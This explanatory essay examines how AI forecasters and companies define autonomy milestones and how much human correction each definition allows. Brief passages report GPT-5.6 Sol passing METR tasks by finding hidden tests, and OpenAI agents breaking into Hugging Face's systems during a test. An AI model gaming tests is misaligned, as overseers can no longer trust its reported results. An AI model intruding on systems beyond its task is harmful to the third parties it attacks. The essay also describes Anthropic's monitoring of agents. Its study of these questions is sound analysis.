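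METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon" to compare AIs working alone with humans. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI and a human get the same improvement for the same cost. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The horizons of six models ranged from $0 to $3,300, so human work was the better buy on any budget above $3,300. The test doesn't cover a researcher who uses the AI for cheap early gains and then takes over, although one would expect people to use it that way.

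### Ten steps at 90% each

Redoing a failed job from the beginning is the kind of correction that takes the most work. A reviewer who catches errors as they happen, like the accountant who looked in on the monthly accounts, can prevent many of these failures. If a job has ten steps and the system gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the job without an error in 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰). If a reviewer repairs four in five errors, each step ends up right 98% of the time, and the share of jobs completed without an error rises to 82% (0.98¹⁰).

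The same numbers convert into a time horizon. Working alone, the system has a 50% chance of getting through 6.6 steps without an error. With the reviewer it gets through 34, about 5.2 times as many. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a system working alone would need about nine months to make up that difference. The other choices in this section convert in the same way:

| Change in the rule | Effect on the horizon | Shift in the date |
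|---|---|---|
| A reviewer repairs four errors in five | 5.2 times longer | 9 months earlier |
| 80% success required instead of 50% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 10.7 times shorter | 12 months later |
| Cheating counts as success, not failure (GPT-5.6 Sol) | At least 24 times longer | At least 16 months earlier |
| Real research at OpenAI replaces test tasks (Naam's estimate) | 33 times shorter | 18 months later |

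These shifts are rough because they combine figures from different models and assume that the trend continues at the same pace for every kind of task. Naam thinks the horizon on real work is growing much more slowly than METR's, which would make the last delay longer. Still, whether a definition allows human correction doesn't look like the largest source of disagreement. Two forecasters who both require unaided work can differ by a year or more because one requires 80% success or is thinking of real projects.

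The ten-step example assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the system misunderstands the instructions in one job out of ten, gets every step of that job wrong, and makes no errors in the others. Each step is still right 90% of the time, but the system completes 90% of jobs without correction. A reviewer who corrects four out of five misunderstandings raises that to 98%, a gain of 8 percentage points instead of 47.

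The reviewer may also consistently miss certain kinds of error. A second reviewer who independently catches four in five of the remaining errors would raise the success rate from 82% to 96%. But if both reviewers miss the same kind of error, perhaps because the output always looks plausible, the second adds nothing.

### What review costs in practice

In the 8-hour example, review could rise from one hour to 3.5 hours before the saving disappeared. Most evidence on whether review stays below such limits comes from software companies, where developers submit each code change as a "pull request" that a colleague can review before it is merged into the shared code.

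*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. AI came to write about 90% of the pull requests. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. After the company announced its goal, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other pull requests of the same size by the same developer in the same month. They also received about 9% more comments.

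A 20% increase in review time would hardly matter to the break-even rule. Raising the review in the example from 60 to 72 minutes changes the total from 5.5 to 5.7 hours. The 20% also refers to elapsed time, which may include time the pull request spent waiting. The number of reviews was the bigger problem, and the company mostly dealt with it by leaving people out of reviews. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

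Public code shows a similar pattern, though it is less clear that AI is the cause. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI software. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when each contributor gets equal weight, so a few very productive people probably account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These people already worked with less review than others before the paper's method could detect any AI-written pull requests. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review.

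These figures measure how much autonomy a system is allowed, not how much it can handle, since a team may skip review because the code is reliable or because nobody has time. In the break-even rule, skipping review saves r but lets every failure through. At a success rate of 50%, half of the delivered jobs would be wrong, so the formula would no longer describe work of the same quality.

When a program can check the work, r falls almost to zero. A system that succeeds on 30% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 97% of the time, and if an automatic test can identify a successful attempt, nobody has to look at the failures. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that AI is far better at this kind of software work than at other kinds. He tentatively estimated that public models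 in March 2026 had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours.

Part of that difference may come from how one measures a task's length. A program that would take one person two years may split into thousands of small pieces, each with its own test, and METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also proposes asking how long each person would have to stay on the project if the supply of people were unlimited. By that standard, many easily checked tasks are much shorter than they look. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour is another reason for caution, because a model that can find the hidden tests can pass them without doing the job.

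The set of tasks that are easy to check can also change. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* argues that a task may look unverifiable partly because current models are bad at it. Reviewers may also get better tools, such as a program that traces every figure in a report to its source. If such a program cut the review in the 8-hour example from an hour to 15 minutes, the break-even success rate would drop from 19% to 9%, even though the system would fail just as often when working alone.

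## Forecasting the Automated Coder

The break-even rule compares a person who uses AI with the same person working without it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, predicts a milestone called the Automated Coder, which is defined by comparing people working without AI to AI working without people. However, the group's preferred method for estimating when this milestone will be reached relies on how much AI speeds up people.

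### A choice that no company faces

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder as an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The choice is hypothetical, since real companies can keep both, and only serves to compare all-human with all-AI engineering.

The comparison sets a lower threshold than it may seem to. Suppose a company's engineers would finish 100 projects a year without AI, the AI would finish 110 without them, and together they finish 2,000. The AI meets the definition, although the company would lose over 94% of its output if it fired the engineers. The definition therefore allows engineers to still contribute, even though AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the milestone as "full automation of coding".

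The definition removes only the software engineers. Managers and researchers stay, and they can still choose the projects and answer for the results. Those who can read code could also correct the AI, and the definition doesn't limit how much correcting they may do. But engineers usually build the AI's harness, so after the layoffs the AI would have to maintain its own.

A reader of AI Futures Project's blog objected that nobody could settle a dispute about whether the milestone had arrived, because a company that made either choice would fall behind its rivals and probably fail, unless its AI was already far past the threshold. The reader also described a range, from a company for which the layoffs would be a catastrophe to one that has already made them because the engineers weren't worth their pay. If companies take years to move through that range, forecasters need to know which point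 counts. One of the forecasters acknowledged these weaknesses but said the alternatives they had considered "all seemed worse".

Another reader suggested watching for when a company's spending on AI reaches a certain fraction of its payroll. This is easier to observe than the hypothetical choice but further from what the forecasters want to know, because a company might spend heavily on AI that its engineers constantly correct, or very little on cheap AI that works alone.

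Their later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They use TED-AI as their definition of AGI when they chart their forecasts. Unlike the Automated Coder, which is compared with a company's staff in one profession, TED-AI is compared with the best people across all white-collar work. A reader complained that the definition is useless without an explanation of "virtually", because getting from 98% of tasks to 99% may be much harder than getting to 98%. The Automated Coder avoids that problem because an AI that fails at some tasks can still be worth more than the whole engineering staff.

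### Dating it by time horizon

The forecasters originally based their predicted date for the Automated Coder on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. They estimated how the horizon grows with "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software. They then guessed what horizon an Automated Coder would need and projected when the trend would reach it.

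Guesses at the required horizon differ widely. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median requirement was an 80% horizon of one year of skilled human work, while Eli Lifland's was 125 years. In an exchange on AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland showed how this difference affects the forecast date. Kokotajlo's settings gave June 2028. Lengthening the horizon's present doubling time from 4 months to Lifland's 4.5 moved the date to October 2028. Raising the requirement from one year to 125 then moved it to December 2029, accounting for 14 of the 18 months of total delay.

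Going from one year to 125 years takes seven doublings, which would last 31 months if each took 4.5 months. The model adds only 14 months because its later doublings take less time. Whether later doublings will be faster is disputed, and Lifland and colleagues count that among the method's "huge weaknesses".

Lifland said their thresholds differ partly because Kokotajlo thinks a lower success rate would be enough. This disagreement partly concerns human help, because the acceptable failure rate depends on who remains to notice failures. The two also disagree about how long the relevant tasks are, especially when many people work on one project in parallel.

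The requirement can also change with the forecaster's impressions. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had cut his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. A forecaster can reasonably conclude from a new model that long tasks matter less than he thought. But when the same model affects both the requirement and the trend, it moves the forecast date earlier in two ways.

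Some people doubt that any finite horizon is the right threshold. Kokotajlo and Lifland's model allows for AI that eventually does things no person could do in any amount of time. Its horizon would then be infinite, and the doublings leading up to that point would come faster and faster. A physicist who commented on AI Futures Project's blog called this unphysical. He estimated that an engineer spends about ten years of a career writing software, so an AI with an 80% horizon of ten years would already be superhuman, and he thought one month might be enough. Going from one month to 125 years takes more than ten doublings, or almost four years at a constant 4.5 months each. The project replied that his view was reasonable and that users of the model can enter a constant doubling time and a lower requirement.

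Another commenter pointed out that METR tests models with a fairly general harness (the software around the model), whereas an AI company would build tools that split a large project into pieces and test each piece. With such tools, a model might be able to do an engineer's job even if its measured time horizon were much shorter. According to the reply, one could reasonably lower the required horizon a little to account for this. How much to lower it depends on whether the AI can build the tools itself, because the company would have fired the engineers who would otherwise build them.

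### Dating it by revenue

The second method replaces task length with the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer. According to AI Futures Project, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The index is rising by about 15 points a year, which would mean tenfold revenue growth each year, but the forecasters expect growth to slow and use a median of fivefold to sevenfold. They then guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn.

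At sixfold annual growth, a guess that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by about 15 months. Revenue is easy to count, but readers of the AI Futures Project pointed out that it can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the milestone. A company can sell more AI without getting much closer to AI that works without coders, suppliers can finance their own customers, and competition can keep prices low even as models improve. Most customers also pay for AI that their employees supervise.

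### Dating it by coding uplift

The forecasters now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1x means no speedup, so the useful quantity is the excess over one. If that excess doubles every d months, the time until the milestone is

months = d × log₂((U_end − 1) / (U_now − 1))

where U_now is today's uplift and U_end is the uplift at which an Automated Coder would exist. Kokotajlo's medians in August 2026 were d = 5 months, U_now = 2 and U_end = 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one of his numbers at a time.

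| Uplift now | Uplift at the milestone | Doubling time | Wait | Date, counted from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04x | 20x | 5 months | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |

The 32x threshold is the median in the full AI Futures Model. The forecasters think it is somewhat too high because the model leaves out the possibility that AI completes some coding tasks less efficiently than people do. The choice between 20x and 32x matters little, since even doubling the threshold adds only about five months to the forecast.

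The estimate of today's uplift matters far more. Changing it from 1.04x to 4x moves the date by two and a half years, and both values have some support in the data. Today's uplift is also less certain than the threshold.

### How much faster programmers are now

The low figure comes from a METR study published in February 2026, which found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these numbers were too low because people were less likely to take part if they expected AI to be useful to them, which would skew the sample towards developers who gain the least. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. METR's upper figure, 1.2x, would put the milestone 33 months away.

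The 4x figure is the geometric mean of responses to an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff. The respondents work with the newest models every day, but they estimated their own speedup and work for the company that sells the tool. Lifland and colleagues think they probably overestimated it. The third source is a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, who put the uplift for all AI research labour at 1.7x. The uplift for coding alone is presumably higher. Kokotajlo's own estimate, after weighing all three sources, is 2x.

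The evidence for the doubling time is weaker. An earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, about Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave an uplift of 1.25x, and seven months later the figure was 4x. The excess over 1x therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both suspect slower growth.

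The two surveys are hard to compare. AI Futures Project notes that the first figure is a median from staff chosen for being among the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, whereas the second is a geometric mean. The forecasters argue that a bias towards optimism wouldn't distort the doubling time unless the bias had grown. That holds if staff exaggerate the excess over 1x by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate the whole speedup, because a small error in a speedup close to 1x is a large error in the excess. If every answer were 20% too high, the true values would be about 1.04x and 3.3x, and the excess would have grown 56-fold instead of 12-fold, doubling about every five weeks.

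### From faster engineers to none

All of these figures describe people working with AI, while the milestone concerns AI working without them. A reader of AI Futures Project's blog argued that even a very large multiplier gives zero when multiplied by zero engineers. The reader therefore thought that evidence of AI working independently should count for much more than evidence about speed.

The objection can be made exact. Let H be the yearly output of the engineers alone, A the output of the AI alone, and J the output of both together. Uplift is U = J/H. The company prefers the AI when A is greater than H, and dividing both sides by J turns this into

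A/J > 1/U

At an uplift of 2x, the AI would have to keep more than half of the joint output after the engineers left. At 20x it would have to keep only 5%, and at 32x about 3%. High uplift therefore makes the milestone easier to reach, which is a good argument for extrapolating uplift. But surveys measure uplift (U), not the share of joint output the AI would keep (A/J), and if the AI produces nothing usable alone, no uplift is high enough to reach the milestone.

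The project replied that AI will take over more and more of the coding until it does all of it, so uplift indicates how close that point is. The earlier example of an eight-hour job supports this. A person who spends an hour and a half on instructions and review can't work more than 5.3 times as fast, even if the AI never fails. To reach 20x, she would have to finish both in 24 minutes, and at that point she would be doing very little of the work.

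But those 24 minutes may be hard to replace. The reader distinguished between a programmer who plans a component and has the AI write it, and a manager who asks for a new feature and leaves the planning to the AI. The programmer might become 30 times as fast before any manager could do without her. Or programmers' uplift might level off while people who can't code keep getting better results from AI, so that managers stop asking engineers for things well before uplift reaches 32x.

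The reader suggested looking at small companies that have successfully shipped software and asking how much coding experience their employees had. An AI company could also try the comparison on a small scale by giving the same projects to managers with AI and no engineers, and to engineers without AI. Like METR, it might struggle to recruit engineers willing to work without AI, but the result would be direct evidence about A and H, which none of the three methods has. METR's time horizon comes closest, but its tasks are tidier than an engineer's.

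### The last tasks people do

Extrapolating uplift also assumes that AI will keep taking over the remaining human tasks at the same pace. If people must still do tasks that took up 10% of the original working time, uplift can't exceed 10x even if AI does everything else instantly, and at 5% the limit is 20x. The simple model has no such limit, so it would give a date for 20x even if engineers always had to do that 10%.

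The full AI Futures Model represents the share of coding tasks that AI can do as an S-shaped curve. The forecasters set the curve's upper limit above 100% so that it passes 100% at a definite point. A limit of exactly 100% would mean that people always did some important coding tasks better than AI, which AI Futures Project considers unrealistic. That is probably right in the long run, but it doesn't establish when AI will master the last tasks. A separate setting controls whether AI masters all the tasks at around the same level of ability or needs much more ability for the last ones. Today's uplift is weak evidence of how hard those last tasks are, because AI can make engineers much faster before it can do them.

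Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, suggests that the part that remains difficult might be "epistemics and alignment", roughly whether the AI judges evidence well and does what its developers intend. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks is an example. An engineer who suspects that a program passes its tests only because the AI found the answers has to read the program, and improving the AI's programming skill doesn't remove that suspicion. Halstead notes that such failures already reduce uplift, so the trend should partly reflect them. The trend could still slow if trustworthiness improves more slowly than technical skill and more skill can't make up for the difference.

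However, one task that is hard to automate need not decide the comparison between the two companies. If engineers review code for security better than any AI, a company without engineers would have more security holes, but it might still prefer that to writing all its code by hand. Such tasks block the milestone only if the AI's other work is nearly worthless without them.

### The medians and their condition

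The forecasters weight the three methods, run the model and then adjust the result by judgment. These are their median dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | Late 2029 | – | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | – | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| 10% to 90% range, August 2026 | January 2027 to April 2030 | January 2027 to January 2050 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

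Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the date the simple uplift formula gives with his own numbers. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more of the work. According to figures a reader copied from the project's website, the uplift version of his forecast gives October 2027 and has about half of the total weight.

The August dates hold only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. AI Futures Project admits that its earlier forecasts were unclear about this. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some forecasters assumed there would be none. Part of the shift in dates between April and August could therefore reflect a change in the question. The condition also makes the forecasts harder to check. If a government limits training and the Automated Coder arrives in 2033,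 the August medians may still have been right about what was feasible.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is some evidence for that date, since task length, programmers' speed and revenue could easily have led to different years. But one person chose the numbers for all three methods, and the methods share the same model of how fast AI improves. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing their numbers, but acknowledge that they may have favoured their existing views anyway. They also disclose that Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift numbers.

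He also compared events with *AI 2027*, which placed the milestone at the start of 2027. The group estimated that the world was moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. A pace of 60% would put it in early 2028. However, the 75% figure combines several measures, and uplift, the one the group trusts most for this milestone, was much further behind schedule than the others and so gave less support to an early date. Part of the reason is that the group had since lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario.

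Lifland and Halstead both forecast later dates than the model does. Lifland allows for mistakes in the model and for a shortage of training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) observed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for TED-AI weren't converging as the dates approached, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model, a definition and most of their evidence, so the two-year gap between their dates for the Automated Coder doesn't imply that they define it differently.

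### The November update

Three months later the forecasts moved again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7x speedup due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

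This 1.7x is a different quantity from coding uplift, and it is harder to achieve than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Progress in AI also depends on computing power, which doesn't increase when a company's engineers work faster.

The update focuses on the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose definition has the same form as the Automated Coder's. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been around 2030. Since AI research involves a lot of programming, his August forecast of January 2030 for the Automated Coder no longer fits his other forecasts.

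The methods behind the new dates don't all give the same result. Extrapolating employees' reports of their own uplift gives mid-2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Keeping only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's 1.7x speedup gives a median of February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2x in May pushes the date later, because it implies slower growth since then than most of those runs show. The forecasters published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn their main conclusions.

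On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and argues that the companies' statements should have prompted much of the revision months earlier. METR's new estimate also describes a company whose researchers still work alongside its AI. Getting from that estimate to a date for AI that replaces the researchers requires the same step as with the programmers, but a larger one, because researchers also decide which experiments are worth running.

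## Thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

Some of the thresholds AI companies set for their own models are research goals that a company can announce it has met. Others are danger levels at which the company promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both kinds, and each defines some of its thresholds by what a person can do with a model and others by what the model can do alone.

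### An intern that takes direction

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set itself the goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 it claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) to have met the first goal. The intern must be able to do well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The automated researcher is supposed to "work under human supervision" on deep learning and on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what its developers intend.

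Neither goal removes people, though press coverage can suggest otherwise. Heaven (2026), for example, described the first goal as an "autonomous AI research intern" in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*.

It is unclear from the definitions how direction differs from supervision. Presumably, people give the intern its tasks one by one, while the researcher would plan its own work and people would step in when something went wrong. OpenAI says people currently set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. An automated researcher could take over judging ideas and still count as supervised.

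The definition of the intern also sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human help. A system that finished one in five three-day tasks, after a dozen corrections each time, would arguably meet it.

OpenAI has published some evidence on how much help its agents get. An AI classifier reviewed tasks that OpenAI's researchers had given to coding agents, estimated how long each would take a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at 4 to 8 hours involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded on 70% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 35% without help. Agents presumably need help more often on tasks that take days, since OpenAI says the need for steering rises with complexity.

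By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of what they wrote.

### The same tasks without the help

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam counts only the tasks in OpenAI's data that agents completed without intervention. Even among tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents completed only 86% this way. He puts the 80% horizon for unaided research work at roughly 15 minutes, close to the 16 minutes in his other essay.

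This count probably understates what the agents could do alone. A researcher may step in because she has changed her mind, or because a hint is quicker than waiting for the agent to find its own mistake. Naam has to treat those tasks as failures, although the agent might have finished some of them. The count is also biased in the other direction, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and presumably avoid the ones they expect to go badly.

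Naam's figure can be used to estimate how much later the intern's date would be if the definition required unaided work. Three eight-hour days are 96 times as long as 15 minutes, or 6.6 doublings. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, as on METR's newest tests, agents would reach three days at 80% reliability after about 24 months, in the summer of 2028, which is later than OpenAI's target date for the full researcher. Requiring only 50% success would bring the date forward. But Naam also found that the July results were similar to the average since January, so the horizon on these tasks may be growing much more slowly than the estimate assumes.

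### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic published a more finely graded measure, the R&D Automation Index, on 17 September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

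| Human role that the reader is willing to allow | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Close direction (AL3 and above) | Over 90% |
| Supervision (AL4 and above) | 26% |
| None (AL5) | 0% |

The share at AL4 had been below 1% in February. Headlines tend to omit the human supervisor. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports the same 26%, but the word "drives" suggests that Claude is working without supervision.

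AL5 is a strange standard for ability because it also depends on what an AI system is allowed to do. To reach it, a system would have to identify a problem, decide what work is needed, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement. A company that requires a person to approve every deployment would always report 0% at AL5, however capable its models became. The 0% reported for Claude is therefore weaker evidence of what Claude can't do than OpenAI's intervention rate is of what OpenAI's agents can't do.

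Supervision at AL4 can also vary a lot. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a human reviewer. These safety checks are separate from the work of the researcher who assigned the task, but a researcher with dozens of agents can't read everything they do either. The index gives the same rating whether she studies the result or glances at it.

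Anthropic's own models rated the work, using Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Written records can also underrepresent human work, because an agent documents everything while a researcher may settle the direction of a project over lunch. If agents wrote more of the documentation in August than in February, that could explain some of the rise from under 1% to 26%, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

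Measures of output give much higher figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that in the second quarter a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The share of code Claude wrote doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

Kwa (2026) estimates how much research output increases when researchers produce eight times as much code. Assuming that a line of code is as useful as before, he concludes that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though he says others at METR disagree. A simple formula shows why the increase is well below eightfold. Suppose research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power a, where a is the weight of coding in the job, and nothing else changes. Eight times the code then multiplies research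 output by 8ᵃ, which is 2 if a is one third and 2.8 if it is one half. The gain is smaller if the extra code is wordier or less useful than the old code.

### Two projects that the original researchers rejected

All of these figures come from the companies. As an independent check, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

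Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may be overly critical when someone else answers their own question. But they know best what a good answer would look like, so their verdict provides a check that counts of code and agent-hours don't. Both projects might qualify for AL4 on Anthropic's scale based on how much work the AI did from a high-level prompt, but neither produced an accepted result.

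The result also fits OpenAI's description of its intern's tasks as "well-defined". Somebody has already decided what would count as an answer to such a task, and making that decision is a large part of open-ended research.

### Whose performance counts as dangerous

The companies' safety frameworks list abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions to take if a model has them. The table paraphrases thresholds from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and from Anthropic's spring 2025 scaling policy, as reported in NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Anthropic has since replaced that policy.

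| Threshold | What would cross it | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Real help for a "novice" in making a known threat | A person with the model |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Help for an expert in developing a new threat, or a full production cycle "without human intervention" | Either |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Attacks on well-defended systems "without human intervention", or from only a high-level goal | The model |
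| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | The equivalent of a skilled engineering assistant for every researcher | People with the model |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | The model, or the whole company |
| Anthropic 2025, weapons | Help for a "moderately-resourced state program" | People with the model |
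| Anthropic 2025, research | Ability to "fully automate" the role of an entry-level researcher | The model |

The biological and chemical thresholds mostly concern whether a model helps people make weapons. This makes sense because a person still has to want the weapon, obtain the materials and do the laboratory work, and a chatbot can't do laboratory work. The important question is whether a person who would have failed alone succeeds with the model. If the thresholds were defined by what a model can do unaided, a model that coaches a beginner through every step would fall below them until a robot could do the laboratory work.

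Testing a threshold of this kind requires a comparison group. If a novice succeeds with the model but would also have succeeded with a search engine and a textbook, the model hasn't added to the danger. The result also depends on who uses the model. It might greatly help a biology student but be of no use to a government laboratory, or the reverse, so OpenAI's threshold for novices and Anthropic's for state programs require different experiments.

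### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues published such an experiment in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks of the kind involved in making a virus, with access to AI models or with only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could only have detected a very large effect on the full workflow. By the usual formula, it would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results of the separate tasks, which many more people completed. They estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a moderate hindrance, no effect, and more than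 a doubling.

The trial is decent evidence that AI models from mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into capable virologists, but it doesn't settle whether they helped somewhat. Much stronger models have come out since. The trial also tested novices, so it has no bearing on a threshold about state programs.

The delay is hard to avoid with this type of threshold. People need weeks to learn laboratory work, and recruitment and analysis take months more, so the company will usually have replaced the tested models by the time a proper trial is finished. To decide about a new model next month, a company must rely on quicker substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory problems. The trial is a reason to be careful with these substitutes, because a model can answer the questions well even when its user cannot carry out the work.

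### Attacks that need no attacker

Cybersecurity is different because everything happens on computers, so a capable enough model could do all of it. Help from a model makes each attacker more productive, but the number of attacks still depends on how many attackers there are. A gang of ten that becomes five times as productive can do the work of 50 people. If a model can carry out attacks without people, a thousand copies of it can run, and the number of attacks is limited by computing power instead.

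An AI system may also cause harm when no attacker is using it. In July 2026, during a test of their abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although no criminal had asked them to. A threshold that measured only help for criminals wouldn't cover an incident like this.

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity allows a person only one role, which is to give the model a high-level goal. This is sensible because a criminal can supply a goal in one sentence, and requiring the model to think of the crime would set the threshold far too high.

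On 7 August, after preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level, OpenAI allowed work on the model only in more secure research environments. In the following week, the number of processors assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Increases elsewhere offset about 85% of that drop, so the restriction mostly moved research to other models. OpenAI later classed Astra as its first Critical model.

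People using a model may be able to carry out dangerous attacks before the model reaches a threshold for unaided attacks. In the earlier example of a ten-step job, a reviewer who fixed four out of five errors raised the success rate from 35% to 82%. A hacker can likewise help an agent that gets stuck halfway into a network, and failed attempts matter less to him than to an employer. OpenAI's lower level, High, covers some of these cases because it includes models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Without such a level, a company could truthfully report that its model can't complete an attack alone, even if gangs were using it in attacks every day.

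### Twice as fast with people in charge

Thresholds for automated research have the same gap, and here it seems to have mattered already. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a staff survey the report relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic also overlooked in its argument that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

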